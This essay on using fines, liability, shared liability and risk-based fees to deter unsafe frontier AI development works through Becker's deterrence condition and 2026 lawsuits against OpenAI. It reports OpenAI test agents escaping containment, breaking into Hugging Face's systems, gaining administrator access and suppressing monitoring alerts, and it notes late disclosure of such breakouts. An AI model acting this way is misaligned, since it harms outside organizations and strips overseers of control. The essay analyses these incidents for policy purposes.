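# Deterring unsafe AI development with penalties when serious failures are rare and institutions forget

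## How a penalty deters, and what changes when failures are rare

Deterrence is restraint that comes from expecting a penalty. A factory owner who fits a filter to avoid a pollution fine has been deterred, and so has a driver who slows down near a speed camera. Governments rely on deterrence wherever they cannot watch everyone constantly. Economists and criminologists have studied it at length, mostly for ordinary crime, pollution and price-fixing. It is also one way to get frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to pay for safeguards such as testing a model before release or limiting what it can access while running.

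A penalty restrains only people who expect it, so deterrence is harder when penalties are rare. Drivers get speeding fines every day, but an AI failure serious enough to bring a very large fine or a ruinous lawsuit may happen only once in decades. According to economic theory, a rare penalty works as well as a frequent one if it is large enough, but this depends on assumptions that are hard to satisfy when failures are rare.

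### What counts as deterrence

Whatever the penalties, a developer may behave safely because something stops it from doing otherwise. For example, a regulator may withhold a licence, or a supplier may refuse to sell it computing hardware. Criminologists call this incapacitation when it follows an offence, and prison is the standard example. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the economic theory, also includes drivers who lose their licences and businesses that lose the right to operate in some field. How long to keep a dangerous party out of action depends on how dangerous it is, not on the odds of catching it. A deterrent penalty generally has to grow as those odds shrink, which is why rarity matters so much for deterrence.

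Compensation makes up for the victim's loss after the harm, but it doesn't necessarily deter. A public disaster fund could compensate victims in full without changing the developer's incentives. Compensation and deterrence are easy to confuse because a lawsuit for damages can do both.

Moral persuasion can also prevent offences, and Becker (1974) treats it separately from punishment. In his model in *Crime and Punishment*, the 1968 essay that founded the modern economics of enforcement, the number of offences a person commits depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all variable for everything else, including the income available from legal work and any respect for the law that education has instilled. If an engineer insists on a safeguard because she thinks it wrong to release the model without it, her motive falls under the catch-all variable. From outside,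 her company may look just like one that fears a lawsuit, so a developer's good record is weak evidence that any penalty is working.

Deterrence can be general, acting on onlookers through the threat of punishment, or specific, acting on a party that has already been punished. Companies seem to respond to penalties on other companies. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) cites bread manufacturers that lowered their mark-ups after the US Department of Justice prosecuted price-fixing, and paper mills that committed fewer water-pollution violations after the Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby. The evidence on specific deterrence is less encouraging, at least for people. Nagin's review of research on crime, *Deterrence*, reports that prison either has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it, compared with punishments outside prison. That finding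 probably has little bearing on how a company would respond to a fine.

A more basic limitation of specific deterrence for AI is that it cannot begin until a failure has happened and someone has been penalized for it. If that failure is a catastrophe, most of the useful deterrence has to be general, coming either from the threat of a penalty or from seeing another developer penalized.

### Fines, damages and lost reputation

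The penalty can take three forms. The state imposes public sanctions, which include fines, prison terms for individuals and restrictions on a business. Liability allows victims to recover damages through the courts. The reputational penalty is what an offender loses, beyond any fine or damages, when customers, investors, staff or partners change their dealings with it.

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies legal methods by the type of sanction, when action is taken, and who takes it. In these terms, a fine and an award of damages differ mainly in who has to start the case. A fine can also come earlier, since an official may act on a dangerous practice before it hurts anyone. Loss of reputation is a third penalty, which lies outside the legal system and which nobody administers. For individuals, though not necessarily for companies, it can be the heaviest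 of the three. Nagin notes that censure and loss of standing may far exceed the formal punishment, and that an arrest alone can trigger them, whatever a court later decides.

Becker converts every punishment into the amount of money whose loss would be equally bad for the offender. Similarly, a single number, S, can represent the total of fines, damages and lost business in money.

### Becker's condition

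Becker's offender is an ordinary decision-maker. He commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring him elsewhere, and he differs from law-abiding people in his costs and benefits rather than in his basic motives. Applied to a developer deciding whether to skip a safeguard, the reasoning needs four quantities:

- b, the yearly saving from skipping the safeguard
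- f, the yearly chance of a serious failure that skipping adds
- q, the chance that such a failure draws a penalty
- S, the size of the penalty

(Becker's own essay uses f for the punishment. Here it always stands for the added chance of failure.)

Some risk remains even with the safeguard in place. Call it f₀. A developer that keeps the safeguard spends b and still faces an expected penalty of f₀ × q × S each year. A developer that skips it saves b and faces (f₀ + f) × q × S. Subtract one from the other, and the background risk drops out. Skipping pays when

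b > f × q × S

The right-hand side is the expected penalty for skipping: the yearly chance of paying because of the missing safeguard, multiplied by the amount.

This derivation assumes strict liability, under which a developer pays for a failure however careful it was. Under a fault rule, a careful developer pays nothing, while one that skips precautions risks the penalty with probability f₀ + f, so a somewhat smaller penalty would deter it. But as Polinsky and Shavell point out, the authority then has to determine what proper care would have been and whether the developer took it. Both are hard to judge for a new technology.

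Now the example. A developer saves $500 million a year by skipping a safeguard. Skipping adds 1% a year to the chance of a serious failure, and half of such failures draw a penalty. The yearly chance of paying because of the missing safeguard is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. Skipping therefore pays when

$500 million > 0.005 × S

and the penalty must exceed $100 billion before the developer does better by keeping the safeguard. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual company. They do show how quickly a small probability inflates the penalty. A fine of $10 billion, enormous by ordinary standards, comes to an expected $50 million a year, a tenth of the saving. Over a decade the developer would save $5 billion and have about a 95% chance of never paying anything on account of the missing safeguard.

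Polinsky and Shavell give a benchmark for judging whether $100 billion is excessive. To make an offender weigh the harm he does as though it fell on himself, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of catching him. A $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of detection calls for a $4,000 fine. In the running example, q takes the place of the detection probability. The safeguard is worth its price to society if 1% of the harm from a failure exceeds $500 million, so the harm must exceed $50 billion. For a harm of exactly $50 billion, where the safeguard only breaks even, the benchmark fine is $50 billion divided by one half, or $100 billion, which matches the earlier calculation. The benchmark is higher for a worse failure.

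### Why theory treats rare and frequent penalties alike

Becker's condition depends only on the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size, so a larger penalty can make up for a lower probability. Polinsky and Shavell's $4,000 fine at 25% deters as much as a $10,000 fine at 10%, since both cost the offender $1,000 on average. For the developer in the running example, a guaranteed charge of $500 million a year, a one-in-ten chance of $5 billion and a one-in-200 chance of $100 billion should all deter equally, because each exactly offsets the saving on average.

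This holds for a risk-neutral actor, one that treats a gamble as worth its average. Becker concluded that a government facing risk-neutral offenders should let the probability of punishment fall close to zero and make the punishment severe, because catching offenders costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. He thought the savings helped to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly but convicted few offenders. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very heavy. In that case, a larger S lowers q, which removes some of the added deterrence.

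Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. A risk-averse offender fears a rare large penalty more than a frequent small one with the same average, so the rare penalty deters him more than the simple formula implies. A risk-lover responds more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. Becker associated this pattern with risk-lovers, and studies of crime mostly find it. A literature review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first in its effect on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin reaches a narrower conclusion, that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. In a randomized trial he describes, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Threats of long sentences have had much less effect. Under California's "three strikes"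 law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third, yet their arrest rates were only about 20% lower than those of a comparable group. Studies of three other increases in the threat of prison found no convincing effect.

The crime research is a reason to doubt that a rare $100 billion penalty can substitute for a frequent small one, but a weaker reason than it first appears, because the findings may not carry over to companies. Long prison sentences add little deterrence partly because people discount the later years. A fine has no later years, and its fiftieth billion costs a company as much as the first, at least while it has the money. Companies may also be more calculating than the people in these studies.

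The stronger reasons lie in what the equivalence takes for granted. The developer must be able to pay, must care about the distant future, must know the true probability of a penalty and must keep it in mind. Each assumption fails in its own way when failures are rare:

- A developer worth $40 billion can lose only $40 billion, so the rest of a $100 billion penalty has no effect on it. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.
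- A penalty that arrives ten years after the decision weighs less than two-fifths as much as an immediate one, at a discount rate of 10% a year. An executive who expects to have left by then may give it no weight at all.
- Behaviour follows the perceived probability, as Polinsky and Shavell stress, and a quiet decade is likely whether the added risk is 1% a year or a tenth of that.
- Even a developer that once had the probability right may let it slip as the last penalty recedes and the people who remember it leave.

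### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" can mean several things here, and the remedies differ.

Penalties may be rare because nearly everyone complies. Polinsky and Shavell observe that under a fault rule, nobody ever pays if every party takes the required care and courts make no mistakes. The absence of penalties is then a sign of success, although onlookers have fewer recent cases to remind them of the threat.

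Violations may be common but rarely detected, as with speeding or tax evasion. The low probability of detection is then partly the authority's choice, because it can catch more offenders by hiring more inspectors or auditors. If it does not, the reason may be the saving that Becker described.

Harm may be rare even when violations are common, and this is the main situation in AI development. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that stores toxic chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. Most such tanks never rupture, so if penalties apply only after a spill, most owners never pay. A developer that skips a safeguard is in the same position, but with a lower chance of causing harm. The triggering failure, the harmful event that must happen before anyone can impose a penalty, usually does not occur.

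More enforcement spending helps much less when failures are rare. Better investigators can raise q, the share of failures that draw a penalty. Raising q from one half to its maximum of 1 would cut the penalty needed in the running example from $100 billion to $50 billion, but better investigation could not lower it further. The penalty also depends on f, the extra 1% chance of failure each year from the missing safeguard, but raising f would mean more failures.

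The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse, because each has few examples to learn from. If a thousand firms used substandard tanks, ruptures would regularly make the news and every owner would hear about them. But if five developers all skipped the safeguard in the running example, together they would add an average of one serious failure every 20 years and one penalty every 40.

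## The penalties AI developers face in 2026

By late November 2026, there was no public record of a court or regulator making an AI developer pay for losing control of its models. California had asked a court to penalize OpenAI over an incident in July, and laws in California, New York and the European Union allowed fines for related conduct, some already and others from January 2027. The fixed amounts in these laws are tiny compared with the $100 billion penalty in the running example, though amounts tied to a company's revenue or profits could be much larger.

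### The Hugging Face incident and the investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. About 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot".

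In the running example, the safeguard is worth its cost to society only if a serious failure does more than $50 billion of harm. Nothing in the public accounts of the July break-in suggests damage on that scale. The break-in was closer to a near miss, an event that does little harm but could plausibly have led to a much worse one. It gave the authorities a reason to act before any disaster.

About two weeks after OpenAI announced the incident, 15 US state attorneys general wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told him to preserve all material relating to it. Iowa's attorney general led the group, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the group also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who report misconduct and stop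 the tests behind the breach until it could show that they were safe. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, and the group thought OpenAI might have broken it, as well as data privacy laws.

Alabama then issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, which the Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 24 August. Alabama was investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to MLex (2026).

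OpenAI made safety commitments to the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in 2025. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he was also examining Anthropic, a rival developer.

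The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has its own inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, which an official confirmed on 30 September. Axios (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

An investigation by itself costs a large company little. It deters mainly by raising q, the chance that a failure draws a penalty, because an authority that cannot establish what happened will struggle to prove a case.

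### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the suit the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI knew that its models could carry out cyberattacks and behaved unpredictably, yet tested them without protections it builds into its released models. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development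 ahead of safety. In the terms of Becker's condition, he is accusing OpenAI of skipping safeguards because the savings, mostly in time, mattered more to it than the risk.

Bonta brings his first claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. His second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, which under California law means a nuisance that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the damage unsafe tests could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs the tests' value to society. Both claims suit a case in which the worst has not happened, because a false assurance about safety is misleading whether or not a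 disaster follows, and much of the nuisance claim concerns risk.

Besides the Hugging Face incident, the complaint cites access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that this figure, which is the company's own count, does not mean 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The difference is easy to miss because Bonta has publicly described Hugging Face as "only one of 80 known incidents."

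Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) puts this allegation at the centre of the case. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

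OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). On the charge of obstruction, he said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

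OpenAI is probably right that other developers share its weakness. Johnson reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But this doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled its customers. It even strengthens the general deterrence case for suing one developer, since the others will be watching.

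The case could teach developers to disclose less, because Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the count of 80. He also cites its early October report that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. If courts set penalties by counting the incidents a company has admitted, a developer that keeps careful records and shares them may pay more than one that does neither. Developers already had reasons to keep quiet. Reuters notes that they often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September, OpenAI published a framework under which it would lean towards disclosing incidents even when their significance was unclear. A heavy penalty based on those disclosures would make such a policy expensive,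 unless staying silent cost more.

The case is still at the allegation stage. No court had ruled on it by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK. Bonta wrote about it in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no ruling.

### What California could collect

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court treated the 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe

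80 × $2,500 = $200,000

and the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. (The complaint also leaves room for up to 100 defendants whom the state has yet to name.) The developer in the running example saves $500 million a year by skipping its safeguard, or about $57,000 an hour. It would make back $400,000 in seven hours.

A court could also count violations by customer instead of by incident. If it counted every customer whom OpenAI misled about safety, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant, and 40 million would bring it to the $100 billion of the running example. But as Becker remarked, judges and juries may balk at very heavy punishments, so a court that expected such a total could choose a narrower way of counting.

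Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, eighty violations would come to only $800,000. Florida is also suing Altman, the chief executive, personally, which may matter more. Unlike a fine on the company, a judgment against him would still be his to pay after he left OpenAI, unless the company or an insurer paid it.

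California also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits that the court finds it gained through the alleged misconduct. This could be far larger than the civil penalties, but it deters less than its size suggests. If the developer in the running example skips its safeguard for ten years, saves $5 billion and then has to hand back every dollar, it ends up no worse off than if it had complied. Any chance of keeping the money therefore makes skipping profitable on average, and here that chance is about 95%. To deter the developer, a court would have to take much more than the saving, such as all the profit from a model released early because the developer had skipped the tests.

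An injunction, a court order to change a practice, might cost OpenAI more than the civil penalties would. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. In the running example, an order to keep the safeguard would cost the developer $500 million a year, the same as complying from the start, so the prospect of an injunction gives it little reason to comply early. Once issued, the order takes the choice away from the developer, so it is closer to incapacitation than to deterrence.

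California has its own reasons to avoid imposing a ruinous penalty. AI-related venture capital in the state was $366 billion for 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. In budget projections, this funding helps turn a state deficit into a surplus. A developer could reasonably doubt that a government with so much at stake would bankrupt it. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that the state will act, but not that it would seek anywhere near $100 billion.

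### Fines under AI laws

California also has a law specifically for frontier developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

California Attorney General Bonta does not appear to have brought a separate claim against OpenAI under SB 53. The caption of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can use a breach of another statute to support an Unfair Competition Law claim. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles conduct that SB 53 penalizes.

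The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied this and said it was complying with the law. The Midas Project cannot sue under SB 53, so its complaint can lead to a penalty under that law only if the attorney general takes it up.

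New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The legislature originally passed a version with maximums ten times as high.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and comes to $300 million for each $10 billion of turnover.

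The table applies each maximum penalty to 80 violations to make the totals comparable. It is not a forecast, because a loss of control during testing may not breach SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

| Law | Maximum fine | Cost of 80 violations | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, per defendant | $200,000 per defendant | Sought from OpenAI |
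| Florida's suit over ChatGPT | $10,000 per violation | $800,000 | Sought from OpenAI |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $80 million | Possible |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $238 million | Possible from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Depends on turnover | Possible |

An EU fine would reach $100 billion only for a company with a turnover of $3.3 trillion. But the $100 billion figure is based on fining developers only after a serious failure, with an assumed yearly chance of one in 200. Regulators can fine a developer under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act for breaking a rule even if no disaster follows, so the yearly chance of a fine could be much higher and the necessary fine much smaller.

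Even then, the maximums may be too low. In the running example, skipping the safeguard saves $500 million a year. Suppose it also breaks EU rules. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined at most $300 million, so it would gain by skipping the safeguard even if it paid the full fine every year. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, and skipping loses money on average if the yearly chance of the full fine exceeds one in three. Under SB 53, California would have to prove 500 violations a year, and collect the maximum penalty for each, to cancel out the saving.

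These laws set no comparable limit on damages. If a failure did $50 billion of harm, the victims could in principle sue for all of it. OpenAI already faces private lawsuits, including more than 30 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and eight states sued it in October over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Reuters. Those cases concern what a chatbot told people, so even if the plaintiffs win, courts would still have to decide whether a developer must pay for what its agents did without instructions.

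### Congress and the White House accord

Congress could replace much of this. Senators have been negotiating over a federal duty of care, which would require AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and over whether federal law should override state law (preemption). Barmann reports that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress on 16 November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some legislators also want independent security audits of the most powerful models.

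A duty of care would normally work as a fault rule, so courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care while companies are still working out how to contain their own agents. OpenAI's argument that every major lab has the same problem could be stronger under such a rule if courts judged care by industry practice. That standard would deter poorly, because developers that all skipped the same safeguard could all look reasonable.

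The possibility of federal preemption can weaken deterrence even before Congress votes. If a federal law overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, their fines would disappear, and depending on the wording, claims like California's might too. A developer that thinks this has an even chance of happening before a state can collect will discount state penalties by half. But a federal duty of care that let victims recover large damages could deter more than the state fines it replaced.

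On 29 September, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It adds no legal penalty and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that broke it would risk only its reputation.

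## How large a penalty would have to be

Even a $100 billion fine written into law may fail to deter a developer, though by Becker's condition it should be large enough to make up for how rare serious failures are. The fine may exceed what the developer can pay, or arrive after the people who made the decision have left. It may also matter less to the developer than the gain from getting to market first.

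### The developer must be able to pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party that cannot pay all the damages it owes (a "judgment-proof" party) takes too little care because it ignores any harm it could not pay for. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would protect its victims rather than itself.

Suppose the developer in the running example can pay at most $50 billion. However large the fine, the expected penalty for skipping the safeguard cannot exceed

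0.01 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $250 million

a year, which is half of what the developer saves. A fine of $1 trillion deters it no better than a fine of $50 billion. Better investigators could help, but even if every failure drew a penalty, the expected penalty would only reach $500 million and the developer would break even. The limit is also what a developer could pay after the failure. That may be much less than its value the day before, because an AI company's value rests largely on future profits that a disaster could wipe out.

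*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses past disasters to illustrate how large the damages could be. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer with $50 billion could cover 40% of the first and about 0.3% of the second.

A developer also stops caring how much worse a disaster might be once the damages exceed its assets. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either case, so it chooses the more profitable release. Negligence, the usual fault rule, gives it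 some reason to choose the safer release, because a jury may then find that it took reasonable care and is not liable.

How much this helps depends on what the care costs. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut the chance to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. Society would want the $200 million programme, which prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million even if it does nothing. A negligence rule could give the developer reason to spend $50 million, if a court would accept that as reasonable care, but not $200 million, which is more than its expected loss.

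In the running example, f₀ is the annual risk that remains even with the safeguard. Under a fault rule, the developer with $50 billion would pay nothing if it kept the safeguard, and would pay with probability (f₀ + 0.01) × 0.5 if it skipped it. The expected penalty for skipping it exceeds $500 million only if f₀ is above 1%. So the fault rule restores deterrence only if the safeguard removes less than half of the total risk.

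Economists don't agree that negligence is always the better rule for firms that might go bankrupt. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a negligence rule induces more care than strict liability when care takes effort, as in Shavell's analysis, but less when care costs money, as most AI safeguards do. Firms that can't pay full damages can even take too much care under some conditions, though *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen when the precaution only limits the size of the harm. One reason they take too much is that victims cannot collect money already spent on precautions, so a firm that might go bankrupt doesn't bear the full cost of its care. This effect is small when bankruptcy is unlikely. If the chance is one in 200, the firm's expected cost for a $500 million safeguard falls by $2.5 million.

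Damages that a developer cannot pay may also make the developer more dangerous. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that expects to go bankrupt has little left to lose between the disaster and the judgment. It might take even larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Making rivals cover the shortfall

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on its risk, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. He borrows the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay a failed insurer's claims.

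Suppose there are five equal developers, each able to pay $50 billion, and one of them incurs the $100 billion penalty. It pays $50 billion and the other four pay $12.5 billion each. The culprit's own expected penalty is still $250 million a year, so skipping the safeguard is still profitable. But each rival now expects to lose $62.5 million a year because the culprit skips it, or $250 million across all four, which gives them a reason to make the culprit stop.

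Friedman hopes developers would agree on common safety practices and outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and set up a mutual insurer that charged careless members more. They would need an agreement like this because a rival that spent $100 million a year policing the culprit on its own would get back only $62.5 million, and each developer still gains $250 million a year by skipping its own safeguard, whatever the others do.

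The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a developer may take more risks if others share the penalty. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the culprit has exhausted its own funds. He is unsure this is wise, because the bankrupt developer might have been close to an important advance in safety, or a less scrupulous company might buy its assets. But making rivals pay sooner would weaken deterrence. If they covered everything above $25 billion, the culprit's expected penalty would fall to $125 million, unless it had to repay them later.

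A more serious problem is that rivals may be unable to see the conduct they are supposed to police. Developers guard their methods from competitors and have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late. If monitoring fails, the scheme compensates victims better, but it makes careful developers pay for a careless one's failures without changing anyone's behaviour. The pool is also limited, since five developers with $50 billion each could cover less than 2% of the cost of another pandemic. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme would do little if courts rarely find developers liable.

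### Charging for the risk in advance

The government could instead collect the money before anything goes wrong. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes a compulsory programme in which the government insures developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain size.

A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely they are. To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. The method pays more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. An expert who believes that most of the others are honest does best by being honest too.

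Suppose a failure would do $80 billion of harm and the developer in the running example carries out one large training run a year. Skipping the safeguard adds one percentage point to the chance of failure, so an accurate fee would rise by $800 million, more than the $500 million saving. The developer can pay $800 million a year much more easily than $100 billion after a disaster. Nobody has to prove a case against the developer, so q no longer matters. The fee works even for a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect damages.

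The method's weakness is its estimate of risk. If the experts put the added risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the fee would rise by only $80 million and skipping would be profitable. Serious failures are too rare for anyone to correct such a mistake quickly. Trout is more concerned about dishonesty, because developers want low fees. He would exclude each developer's answers when calculating its fee, make sure independent experts outnumber developers, and fine anyone who colludes. But honest experts can still be wrong, and Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

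The fee must also depend on each developer's safeguards. Trout criticizes the US programme for nuclear power because it charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which has the same flaw unless the fee also varies with each developer's safeguards.

### The penalty must not come too late

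At a discount rate of 10%, a penalty imposed five years from now counts for 62% as much as one imposed today. If the courts took five years after a failure to impose the $100 billion penalty in the running example, the expected penalty for skipping the safeguard would fall from $500 million to $310 million. The penalty would have to rise to $161 billion to make up the difference.

The long wait for a failure does not reduce the penalty's weight in the same way. Each year the developer saves $500 million and takes on that year's added risk, so the relevant delay is the one between that year's decision and any payment that results from it. This delay can be long even without a court case, because a flaw in a model may do no damage until years after its release.

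Executives may look less far ahead than their company does. An executive with a 20% chance of leaving each year has only a 33% chance of still being there in five years. If she also discounts future losses at 10% a year, and cares about a penalty only while she works at the company, a penalty five years away has about 20% of the weight for her that an immediate one would.

| Delay before payment | Weight to the company | Chance the executive is still there | Weight to the executive | Penalty needed to deter the company | Penalty needed to deter the executive |
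|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 year | 91% | 80% | 73% | $110 billion | $138 billion |
| 5 years | 62% | 33% | 20% | $161 billion | $491 billion |
| 10 years | 39% | 11% | 4% | $259 billion | $2.4 trillion |

The last column assumes that the executive weighs the company's savings and penalties as if they were her own, but only until she leaves. This assumption is too pessimistic if she keeps shares in the company or is owed pay that arrives years later. Courts can offset the company's discounting by adding interest to the penalty, but this doesn't help if the executive expects to leave before the penalty is imposed.

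Personal liability still applies to an executive after she leaves the company. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable if their company causes a catastrophe without having employed independent evaluators. A personal penalty can be much smaller than a corporate one because an executive does not receive the whole $500 million. Suppose skipping the safeguard adds $2 million a year to her pay. A one-in-200 chance of losing $1 billion in five years would cost her about $3 million a year, enough to deter her. But few executives have $1 billion to lose, so people can be judgment-proof too.

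### The penalty must outweigh the prize for being first

The calculation so far includes only the money the developer saves by skipping a safeguard. Skipping it may also save time, which could be worth far more. If the time saved raises the developer's chance of winning a $200 billion market by ten percentage points, the benefit for that year rises from $500 million to $20.5 billion, and the penalty needed to offset it rises from $100 billion to $4.1 trillion.

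Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study this kind of race as a repeated game in *To regulate or not*. Two developers have to complete a number of steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. At each step they can play SAFE, which costs money, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and is s times as fast. (This s is unrelated to the penalty S.) A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. At each step its conduct may also come to light, and it then loses the income from that step. The simulations have many players, who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

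In a short race the prize matters much more than the income from each step or the cost of safety. The outcome then depends on two comparisons:

- Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they get it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The safe pair does better if 1 > (1 − p) × s, which means p > 1 − 1/s.
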